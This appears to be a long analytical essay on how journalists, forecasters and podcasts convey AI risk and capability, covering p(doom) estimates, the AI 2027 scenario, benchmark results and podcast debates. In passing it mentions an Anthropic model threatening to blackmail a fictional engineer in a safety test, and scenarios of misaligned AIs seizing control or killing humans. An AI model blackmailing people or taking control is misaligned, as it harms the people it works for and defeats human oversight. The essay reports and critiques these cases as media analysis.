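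A headline can also be too short to include the condition attached to an estimate. Paul Christiano wrote in September 2026 that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. "Most people could die, says AI safety researcher" would be an accurate quotation, but it would omit both conditions. To turn his statement into a p(doom), a reporter would need to know how likely he thinks those conditions are to be met.

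Christiano's remark appears in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), which explains that inside a lab a 10% p(doom) "can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty". Elsewhere, it says, almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. This explanation is useful to readers who saw Hubinger's estimate of over 10% and assumed he had calculated it. But uncertainty isn't reassuring in itself, since sensible passengers would also leave a plane if its engineers had no idea whether the risk of a crash was 1% or 30%.

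### LEAP's three scenarios

Researchers can change the meaning of a forecast before any journalist sees it. In its first survey, the LEAP panel described three scenarios for the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could make coffee in some modern homes. With rapid progress, AI would write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompete any human software engineer. The moderate scenario fell between these two, and the survey had no option for progress slower than the slow scenario.

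A critic objected that even the slow scenario came close to AGI. One of the report's authors replied that panellists were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covered anything less advanced, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Leaving out a lower option may still have raised people's expectations.

The Forecasting Research Institute made a clearer mistake in reporting the answers. It wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. But the question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, looking back at the end of 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 20% for "rapid" while giving it no chance. Similarly, a candidate predicted to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

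By early December 2025 the institute had accepted the criticism and changed both the report and the announcement. They now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. This wording is accurate, but so awkward that a reporter on deadline might change it back to "a 23% chance". It would have been better to ask the experts directly how likely each scenario was, though the organisers would then have needed another way to score the answers.

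### What the superforecasters meant

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, made a different complaint about LEAP a few months later. The panel had forecast when AI would beat a superforecaster benchmark on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" in a blog post about the results.

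Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) compares the blog post with a passage from the full report that the post left out. There, forecasters explain why an early AI win might not mean much. The human benchmark was fixed in 2024, many questions are about weather, sports or financial data, and AI systems get repeated attempts. One respondent said that with enough evaluations, some system would eventually beat the benchmark by chance.

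Good Judgment's main point is fair. A person can predict an early win because the test is easy for AI to beat, and calling that person "bullish" gives readers nearly the opposite impression. The institute could have prevented this with one more sentence about the test. However, the blog post did say that the significance of the achievement was "debated", and the superforecasters did give the earliest date. Good Judgment also has a commercial reason to play down AI forecasting.

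### How "AI 2027" became a prediction

"AI 2027" is a detailed story about the near future, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the story, AI agents create smarter and smarter versions of themselves. In one of its endings, the AIs kill all humans by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres.

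In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast, and answered "Sort of no". Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. They kept 2027 because he still considered it the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. The most likely year can have a probability of only 20%, leaving an 80% chance that the event happens in another year or never. Other team members had later medians, and Alexander suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which means about four in five possible futures would be slower.

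The authors have kept a public record of how their views changed. A post by the AI Futures Project, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), gives these median dates for AGI, except that Kokotajlo's first one is for the intelligence explosion:

| When they said it | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland, a co-author |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
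| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The Irish Examiner reported the later dates under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which presents one ending of the story as a schedule. The article is more accurate, and says that the new forecast puts superintelligence at 2034 and includes no date for humanity's destruction. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reports that the authors had predicted autonomous AI research would "likely occur by 2027", then gives Kokotajlo's explanation that 2027 had never been a certainty.

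The forecasters' dates moved later by between two and a half and four years in nine months, which is a lot for forecasts about the next decade. The two articles make this look like a retreat by forecasters who had been proved wrong. But Kokotajlo's median had earlier moved much further in the opposite direction, from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, according to the AI Futures Project's reconstruction.

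AI 2027 contributed partly to the confusion about its forecast because its title names a year that most of its authors thought was too early. Telling the future as a story also makes it easy to overestimate how likely it is. Each added event makes the story more vivid but less likely, because all of the events have to happen. If five events each have an 80% chance once the earlier ones have occurred, the chance that all five happen is only about 33%. A scenario can still help people work out what to do if things move quickly, even if they don't believe that will happen.

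### Should these numbers guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argue that estimates of the probability of extinction caused by AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of earlier fires, and an engineer can use well-tested physics to estimate the chance that a bridge will fail. Extinction caused by AI has no earlier cases and no tested theory, so the estimate is a personal judgement expressed as a number. It is also hard to tell whose judgement to trust, because accuracy on short-term questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament was almost uncorrelated with how worried people were about extinction. Writing in Scientific American, Dietterich doubts that most survey respondents carry out a careful risk analysis. He would rather fund research that does.

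AI Impacts replies in its FAQ that nobody can avoid guessing. A government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is guessing how large the harms and benefits will be, even if no official writes down a probability. The guesses of many fairly well-informed people may be better than the unstated guess of whoever has to decide.

Suppose a policy costs *c* and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that has probability *p* and would cost *L*. The policy is worth adopting if *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *c*/*L*. A government that rejects the policy on these grounds implies that *p* is below *c*/*L*. So refusing to estimate the probability still implies an upper limit on it, though not a particular number.

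How much precision a government needs depends on the policy. If it costs a thousandth of the loss, the threshold is 0.1%, and the superforecasters' 0.38%, the tournament experts' 3% and the surveyed researchers' 5% all favour it. If it costs 4% of the loss, only the researchers' figure does. They were also answering a different question, one with no deadline that counted disempowerment as well as extinction, so the decision could turn on the wording of a survey. (Real policies would only reduce the risk, which raises the threshold, and people disagree enormously about how to value the loss of all future generations, which could lower it to almost nothing.)

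Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that p(doom) estimates are unreliable is therefore much stronger against using them to justify a worldwide halt to AI development than to justify a rule that puts little burden on companies, such as requiring them to report serious incidents. That unreliability also makes a low p(doom) a poor reason to rule out a halt.

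## Coverage that understates what AI can do

Test results about AI can mislead people when they are out of date. Researchers test the models they have, then spend months writing up the results. Reporters cover the paper, and columnists and podcast guests quote it for years as a fact about AI in general. By the time someone quotes a study of a chatbot, the company may have replaced the chatbot several times. Studies of aspirin don't go out of date this way because the drug hasn't changed.

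This error is easy to miss because the study can be sound and the quotation almost exact, often with only "could not" changed to "cannot".

### How fast a score goes out of date

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most for clients on freelance websites. The projects included video games, product designs, architecture and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. AI agents received the same instructions and files as the professionals, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least equal to the professional's work. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

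Just over a year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. That is about 95 of the 230 projects that Mazeika and colleagues keep private for scoring, up from about six. A columnist who wrote in November 2026 that AI fails at 97% of freelance work could have cited a real study but would have understated the best model's score by a factor of 16. The newer score may not be typical of leading models, since Anthropic's table gives only about 21% for two others, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

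Mazeika and colleagues warned in the original paper that the score might rise quickly. A pass rate counts a nearly acceptable design and an empty folder as equal failures, so it can stay near zero for a long time while the work improves. The team therefore also asked judges which of two agents had come closer to finishing each project, and newer models were steadily improving on that measure. A reporter who sees a score near zero should ask how close the failures were to passing.

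### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The study tested the models on four kinds of puzzle that could be made harder one piece at a time. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks and began to fail at eight.

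On every puzzle, the models' accuracy fell to about zero beyond a certain size. Near that point they also began to write fewer intermediate steps, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods might be running into "fundamental barriers", but acknowledged that the puzzles were a "narrow slice of reasoning tasks".

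The Guardian reported in a headline that advanced AI suffered a "complete accuracy collapse" on complex problems, though the study tested only four puzzles. Marcus asked in his newsletter whether the study was a knockout blow for large language models. The models tested were already four or five months old, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both released stronger ones that spring.

Some of the collapse may come from the scoring, because one wrong move spoils a whole solution. Suppose a solver gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and mistakes are independent:

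| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

This solver is equally capable at every size, but its accuracy falls sharply as the size increases. A person writing out 4,095 moves by hand would probably make a mistake too.

A reply called *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued that the study had mistaken limits on the length of an answer for limits on reasoning, and had marked models as failing when they didn't solve impossible puzzles. Its human author, Alex Lawsen, credited Claude Opus with most of the writing, and later said that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes. The reply is right about the impossible puzzles. One of the study's four puzzles involves ferrying pairs of people across a river, and under its rules a three-person boat can't get six or more pairs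 across. The point about length is weaker. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens, or fragments of words. At about ten tokens per move, a full solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 13 disks would exceed that limit, but one with eight disks would need only about 2,600 tokens.

Neither objection explains why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in a river puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the model had seen fewer examples of the river puzzle in training. So the study found a real weakness in the models of early 2025, which were unreliable at carrying out long procedures by hand and much better at some puzzles than others.

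The Apple study's suggestion of a fundamental barrier to reasoning has held up much worse. Six weeks after the paper appeared, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have to write full proofs. Like the models in the study, these were language models trained to reason at length. Their results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the study proves such models cannot reason.

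### The 95% of company pilots

In the summer of 2025, Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *The GenAI Divide*, a report on how businesses were using generative AI. It drew on interviews with people at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at conferences and a review of more than 300 publicly announced projects. Fortune ran a headline saying that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, and commentators soon repeated the number as evidence that the technology didn't work.

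The 95% figure came from data on AI tools built for particular business tasks. About 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had tried one in a pilot, and 5% had put one into regular use with a marked effect on productivity or profit. The other 95% therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, about one in four succeeded (5 out of 20). Fortune's mistake also appears in the report's own summary, which describes the 5% as a share of pilots.

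General chatbots did better, and about 40% of organisations reported deploying them. Only about 40% of companies had bought an official subscription, but employees at more than 90% regularly used personal chatbot accounts for work, which strongly suggests that the technology was useful. The researchers mostly blamed tools that didn't fit into a company's routines or learn from its feedback. The researchers were also developing infrastructure for AI agents, so they had an interest in that diagnosis.

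A pilot can fail because the model is bad, because nobody connected it to the right database, or because the staff preferred ChatGPT. The 95% figure combines all of these, so it was a poor measure of what AI could do even when it was new. Commentators who used it to argue that businesses were slow to profit from AI had a stronger case. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye still observed in *We tried to automate Epoch* that AI's economic impact seemed to be growing more slowly than its test scores.

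### GPT-5 and the stall

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, Sam Altman compared using it to talking to an expert with a PhD. Users soon posted examples of its mistakes. Marcus called the model overdue, overhyped and underwhelming, and within a week The New Yorker asked in a headline what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this.

The disappointment with GPT-5 had a lot to do with its name. Many people expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which had taken nearly three years. But OpenAI had released several stronger models since GPT-4, including o3 in April 2025, so anyone who had kept up with them saw only four months of progress in GPT-5.

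METR's measurements showed no slowdown. The longest software tasks that GPT-4 could complete half the time took a person around five minutes. For o3, that length was about an hour and a half. If it doubles every seven months, it should grow by a factor of 2^(4/7), or about 1.5, in the four months between o3 and GPT-5, reaching about two and a quarter hours. METR's estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes.

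The New Yorker article made a narrower argument than its headline. It said that making models bigger no longer improved them as much as it once had, and that companies had turned to refining models after initial training. This was a reasonable description of 2025, but it was a mistake to assume that refinement would achieve little. At the 80% success rate used in the LEAP survey, GPT-5 managed tasks of less than half an hour, compared with the 3.1 hours that METR reported the following May. Many experts had also expected slower progress, and some commentators, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, have since said that they were wrong.

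### Doubting a checked proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions must stay smooth or can "blow up", with speeds becoming infinite. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that a flow can blow up under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's September article "Why would you ruin your career?", about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

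Three days later the commentary site Science and Culture quoted a Wired passage about the result and wrote, without giving a reason, that "the jury is still out about that big math advance". Its article argued that the technology press was spreading a convenient panic about AI, and a weaker result would have suited that argument.

OpenAI's proof had already been checked by computer, so there was less need to wait for other mathematicians to review it. Waiting is usually wise because long proofs often contain errors that take months to find. For a computer check, someone writes the proof in a formal language, and a program confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the intended problem, but the statement is far shorter than the proof. The official description of the prize problem explicitly allows an outside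 force, so the proof settles the problem as set, even if a sceptic might ask whether the force made it too easy.

In a separate dispute over credit, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and, according to Live Science, says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof that blowup can occur without an outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao described the proof in a post that month.

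What the result shows about AI depends partly on who came up with the approach, which a proof checker can't settle. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important part of the approach and the agents carried it through, whereas if OpenAI is right, the agents also found the approach. The theorem is true either way, so a correction to Wired could fairly have said that the credit is disputed, but it was not fair to say that "the jury is still out" on the advance.

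### What the sceptics get right

Commentators had reason to be wary of OpenAI's announcements about mathematics. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI executive, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers that Bloom didn't know about, which was useful but much less impressive than solving the problems itself. Weil deleted the post.

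Promises about products have a similar record. Musk thought AI would probably surpass any single human by the end of 2025, but it did not. Morris (2026), in *VET*, a paper that classifies common stories about AI, points out that self-driving taxis have spread far more slowly than their makers first predicted, even though they now have a better safety record than human drivers. Regulation, infrastructure and public distrust slowed their spread.

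Sceptics are also right that a benchmark score doesn't directly measure an effect on the economy. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves dealing with people, along with some kinds of programming that were hard to grade, and their projects cover 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance site Upwork. Claude Fable 5.2's 41.3% is therefore a share of those projects, not the share of remote jobs that AI could take over.

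Hong and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI give several reasons why test scores overstate how useful AI models are. Test designers often want to tell new models from old ones, which doesn't require comparing them with people. They favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. Hong and colleagues instead tried models on Epoch's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two averaged 65% of the marks. In February, their colleague Anson Ho had run a smaller trial in which AI failed every task. Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

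But somebody may still have to redo work that earns 65% of the marks. A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but he limits the term to intellectual tasks done on a computer, which he notes are only part of the work in most jobs.

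Morris uses the name "AI Denial" for the view that AI is harmful, barely works and will improve slowly, and gives Marcus and Bender as examples of people who hold it. She cites AI's new mathematical results, its discovery of security flaws that human experts had missed, and the rapid spread of coding tools, all of which are good evidence that AI is useful. But she is wrong to suggest that these critics contradict themselves when they say both that AI is ineffective and that people may adopt it too quickly, because a bad tool does more damage the more people rely on it. The hospital software that missed two thirds of sepsis cases, for example, was dangerous because hospitals were using it.

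## How podcasts present AI risk

An AI researcher usually gets a sentence or two in a news report but may talk for hours on a podcast, often as the only guest. When Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu went on Dwarkesh Patel's show in April 2025 to explain why they expected AGI to take decades, the episode ran for three hours and eight minutes, according to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025).

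A long podcast interview with one guest lets listeners hear the reasons and conditions that a headline leaves out. But nobody with a different view is there to object, and the host is often the only person who could catch a mistake. Few podcasts have anything like a newspaper's corrections column, and people who have already heard an episode are unlikely to see a note added later.

In *AI's Most Dangerous Truth*, an episode of the technology podcast Digital Disruption, the journalist Gregory Warner made two mistakes in an answer of about three and a half minutes, which the host called "really well said". Warner said that a person working with a fairly weak chess computer can beat any person and any computer. That was roughly true in the mid-2000s, but chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing, so the claim understates AI. He also said that an Anthropic model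 had threatened to blackmail "the user", when the target was a fictional engineer in a test. Warner did mention that it was a test, but his wording makes a staged experiment sound like something that happened to a customer.

Most checking of podcast claims happens afterwards and elsewhere. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz summarises an interview point by point and comments on each one. Liron Shapira, who hosts a show called Doom Debates, devoted a 2024 episode to rebutting the investor Martin Casado's interview on another podcast. Almost two years later, in *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, Shapira republished the episode and said his own claims were ageing well. He was assessing his own work, and Casado wasn't there to answer. Listeners also have to know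 that such replies exist and look for them.

### What Lex Fridman's guests disagree about

Lex Fridman has interviewed enough people about AI for researchers to compare their arguments systematically. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) set out to find where the arguments of optimists and pessimists first diverge. The September 2026 revision covers episodes 1 to 493 of Fridman's podcast.

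Three language models coded the podcast transcripts. Two did each main step separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. The models summarised what each guest said and broke every argument into a conclusion and its premises, including any that the guest needed but hadn't stated. This gave 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects. The models labelled these as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral, then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic.

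There were 9,182 such pairs on extinction. The models first classified each pair by whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions, and labeled 7,526 (82%) incompatible. For jobs the figure was only 37%, so much of the apparent disagreement about employment may be people making different but compatible points.

For each real disagreement, the models then looked for the premises that clashed. If settling one clash would make another disappear, only the first counts as a root. Truong and colleagues sorted the roots into five types:

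| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements about extinction | Example from a guest's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | Gradual progress lets engineers add safeguards as they go (LeCun) |
| Forecast | 25.7% | Superintelligence will arrive gradually (LeCun) |
| Factual | 19.0% | No complex software has stayed free of bugs indefinitely (Yampolskiy) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof (Andreessen) |
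| Definitional | About 4% | Claims that nobody can test are speculation, not science (Andreessen) |

About 85% of the root disagreements were about how the world works or what will happen. Only 11% were about values, and that figure includes disputes over what counts as good evidence, like the one raised by investor Marc Andreessen. Values and definitions mattered more only in arguments about AI companions.

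LeCun and Yampolskiy appeared on Fridman's podcast 15 episodes apart. Their arguments conflict on seven points, which come down to three questions. The first is whether superintelligence will arrive slowly enough for safeguards to keep up. The second is whether well-behaved AIs could defeat rogue ones. The third is whether the usual pattern in technology, in which people find countermeasures to each new danger, applies to a failure that allows no second chance. Researchers could make some progress on all three, but Fridman interviewed the two men separately, so his listeners had to work out the questions for themselves.

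The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Two people checked some of the extracted arguments and, in the final round, found no invented claims and few omissions. The categories are less reliable. An earlier version of the study found only one root disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy, over whether anyone can control a superintelligence, and classed it as factual. Truong and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment in which language models too often attributed disagreements to differences in causal beliefs, so the 40% may be too high.

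The small share for values could be too low. In the earlier version, which used 463 transcripts, guests left more than 90% of their moral premises unstated and the models filled them in. Models will probably fill in premises that everybody shares, such as that human extinction is bad. Two guests who would accept very different risks to cure cancer could then appear to agree.

The earlier version also suggests that listeners may not hear the full reasoning even in a long interview. About 96% of the arguments left out at least one premise. Guests left about half of their causal premises unstated, and premises of this type were behind the largest share of root disagreements. Some omissions are normal, since people rarely spell out every step in conversation, but a host could fill many of the gaps by asking how one thing is supposed to lead to another.

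Old episodes also remain available long after the evidence changes. LeCun told Fridman that a language model does not meaningfully help anyone design biological weapons beyond what search engines and libraries offer. In 2025, several developers tested their models and could not rule out such help, but anyone who plays the interview now will hear his claim without those results.

### Specialist, informed and general shows

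AXRP, short for the AI X-risk Research Podcast, is highly specialised. Its host, Daniel Filan, talks to researchers about particular pieces of their work and publishes full transcripts. Episode titles include "Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet" and "Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy". By episode 49 the show had released 58 episodes, including those with decimal numbers such as 38.4, and only four guests had appeared twice. Filan wants to discuss how research might reduce existential risk, so the show is unlikely to feature many people who think the whole subject is a mistake.

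Patel's show is technically informed, but its guests come from a wider range of fields. In 2026 they included Amodei, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, and Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics. Patel knows enough to press guests on technical claims, and he sometimes returns to old ones. In *Grant Sanderson*, he recalled asking Sanderson three years earlier whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would simply be AGI. Sanderson had answered that it would be one more benchmark, and Patel told him that this had turned out to be correct. (The episode's sponsors included two AI products, Google's Gemini and the coding tool Cursor.)

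Even an informed podcast host can neglect AI risk. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Mowshowitz complains that the interview had essentially no discussion of alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Patel instead kept returning to whether models can learn on the job. Amodei did mention catastrophic risk, but Mowshowitz thinks the conversation played it down. Listeners would find such an omission harder to notice than a factual error, because everything they heard could have been true.

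The comedian Joe Rogan and the entrepreneur Steven Bartlett, who hosts The Diary of a CEO, interview guests about AI and many other subjects. Hosts like these can ask what an ordinary listener would ask, and a guest who has to answer in plain language may explain things better than on a specialist show. But these hosts are less likely than specialist hosts to know when a guest's opinion is unusual among researchers.

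VoiceRank's *AI Safety*, an index of podcast episodes on the subject, gives some idea of how shows for a wide audience present it. Its titles include "Is It Already Too Late To Control AI?" and "Rogue Coordinated AI SWARM Commits Secret CRIME SPREE". Of the ten guests it ranks, only Yampolskiy appeared on more than one show, with one episode on each of four shows. He is nearly certain of catastrophe, so someone who kept hearing him could easily think his view was typical. However, the index has only 15 episodes on AI safety, far too few to establish that the same handful of guests dominates.

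Audiences are even harder to compare. Joe Rogan's podcast is one of the most popular in the world, and AXRP clearly has a much smaller audience, but hosts rarely publish download figures. YouTube view counts don't show how much of a three-hour conversation people heard.

### The Last Invention

A documentary series can avoid some of the problems of the long interview, because its producers speak to many people and can check what they said before release. Longview's *The Last Invention*, which began in 2025, is the most ambitious documentary podcast about the dispute over AI risk. Warner, its host, told Digital Disruption that he became absorbed in the subject when he realised that the people making AI thought it might kill everyone. News coverage at the time was mostly about deepfakes and jobs. He and his colleagues wanted to introduce listeners to the larger debate in a way that didn't "just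 freak people out".

Longview's series *The Last Invention* tells the history of AI largely through people and their rivalries. One episode describes how a shared fear of an "AI dictatorship" started the competition that led to ChatGPT. Bengio, the reporter Karen Hao and Kevin Roose of The New York Times all appear in it. Longview's notes for the episode link to Elon Musk's interview on Rogan's podcast, which it used as material. A later episode covers a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico where researchers committed to developing AI cooperatively and safely. According to Metacast's summary of the argument, competition between companies and countries has since overwhelmed that commitment.

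In November 2025, Longview presented three camps in turn. The "doomers" want to stop superintelligence, the accelerationists want to build it quickly, and the "scouts" look for a narrow path between abundance and disaster. This gave each camp far more room than a quotation near the end of a news story would. But all three camps expect AI to become enormously powerful, so people who doubt that, or who expect institutions to slow its effects, didn't fit into any of them.

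Longview released an episode on the sceptics on 20 February 2026, three months after the others. The episode separates three arguments that news stories often lump together. Ed Zitron, who writes Where's Your Ed At, represents the view that the AGI race is a con. Marcus represents the view that language models can't reach AGI without new ideas, and Narayanan expects AI to be powerful but slow to spread. Evidence against one argument may not weaken the others. For example, a new mathematical proof by an AI system counts against the claim that the technology is a con, but hardly affects a prediction that hospitals will adopt it slowly.

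Covering AI risk through individual people also has limits. In April 2026 Longview released an interview with Daniel Moreno-Gama, whom prosecutors had charged with attempting to kill Sam Altman. Its reporters had first contacted him months before the attack, when he was posting online as "Butlerian Jihadist". He told them how he came to believe that humanity's survival depended on stopping AGI. The interview is a valuable record of one man's reasoning, but it can't show how often warnings about extinction lead people towards violence.

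Even a well-made series loses detail when others condense it. StationLM's *The Last Invention*, an automatic summary of the first episode, reports that "experts now believe AGI could arrive within 2-5 years" without naming the experts or giving a probability. The median expert on the LEAP panel expected AGI around the middle of the century, under a demanding definition of the term.

In 2026, NPR journalist Ben Bradford built an episode around a single researcher's argument, the case for existential risk made by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. In *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes*, Grace (2026) wrote that she was thrilled with the result. Her reaction is good evidence that Bradford represented her fairly, which researchers often complain that journalists fail to do, but it is not evidence that her argument is right, since she already believed it.

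### A commentator changes his forecast

Patel makes forecasts as well as interviewing guests, and his timelines have become much shorter. As a guest on the Limitless Podcast in July 2025, he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. In an essay published on 13 November 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would probably have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thought that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months. He wrote that by 2030 it would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

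In the essay, Patel explains what changed his mind over the previous three months. METR had spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from its use of AI. Anthropic had reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Patel had also watched AI solve one famous mathematical problem after another.

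The argument from mathematics is roughly that AI is now extremely good at well-defined problems whose answers a computer can check, but there is little evidence that it can ask deep new questions. This is a serious limitation in mathematics, where people mostly want new ideas and care less about solving an isolated conjecture. AI companies have the opposite priorities, because they can use a training recipe that produces a better model even if nobody understands why it works. AI's skill at checkable problems could therefore speed up AI research much more than it advances mathematics as a whole.

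The argument's weak point is its assumption that AI research is as easy to check as a proof. Eleven days later, Patel answered critics by name in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Cindy Wu had objected that most of the work lies in choosing measures that a system can't cheat and in producing the right data. Patel replied that researchers already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. His evidence on data was a study he had paid for, which compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did.

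That result partly supports Wu, since it means progress depends heavily on data. Patel answers that the improvements came mostly from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can do without being experts in anything else. This is plausible for predicting text but less clear for open-ended research, where AI agents did badly in Kapoor and colleagues' first trials. Patel also conceded to another critic that current models are still worse than people at almost everything.

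Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but thinks Patel and others should have made a large part of it months earlier. He asks whether people really needed three METR researchers to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about themselves. A journalist probably should need that confirmation, because the companies have an interest in how fast people think they are moving. It was therefore reasonable to give METR's assessment more weight than theirs.

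Patel stated his old view, his new one and his reasons, so others can argue with him about the evidence. Few commentators do this when they change their minds. His forecasts are still hard to compare, because the one from 2025 was about AGI and included a percentage, while the essay's opening is about superintelligence and includes a date but no percentage.

His public statements also include evidence that nobody else can examine. In an October interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Patel described an unnamed Anthropic employee who expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months. Patel said that when he asked why, the employee mentioned inside information and said, "I can't talk about it." *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026), a post on the political blog Hot Air, then used the anecdote as a sign of how fast things were moving behind the scenes.

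Other shows now invite Patel as an authority. Triggernometry, a British interview show, introduced him as a leading commentator on AI. The Long Game, a foreign-policy podcast, presented his forecast in *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* a day after the essay appeared. Its hosts also listed METR's assessment and OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes result among their references, so listeners could check the evidence themselves.

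### Two guests at once

On 27 November Patel brought together Erdil, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The format is less common than the single interview, but Bankless, for instance, also ran a debate between a sceptical professor and an author of "AI 2027".

Patel began by saying that Kokotajlo believed AI was likely to kill everyone within the next few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying he thought people would probably lose control and misaligned AIs would be in charge unless AI companies slowed down substantially, not that everyone would probably be dead in a couple of years. Listeners benefited from hearing the correction straight after the mistake. Erdil could also explain his doubts to someone who held the view he doubted.

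Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI repeatedly improves itself without more computing power or new real-world data. This cycle might fit ten years of progress into six months if the gains stay large enough, but it would soon stop if each gain is harder to get than the last. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to be confident in the fast version and gave it a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

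The notes to the episode, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), replace Erdil's range with "around 20%". The change is small, but it drops the lower half of his estimate, and more people may read the notes than listen to the episode. Patel also writes there that he had expected a debate but found more agreement than he anticipated. Both guests thought that even the lower probability required a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it might later need a treaty on superintelligence.

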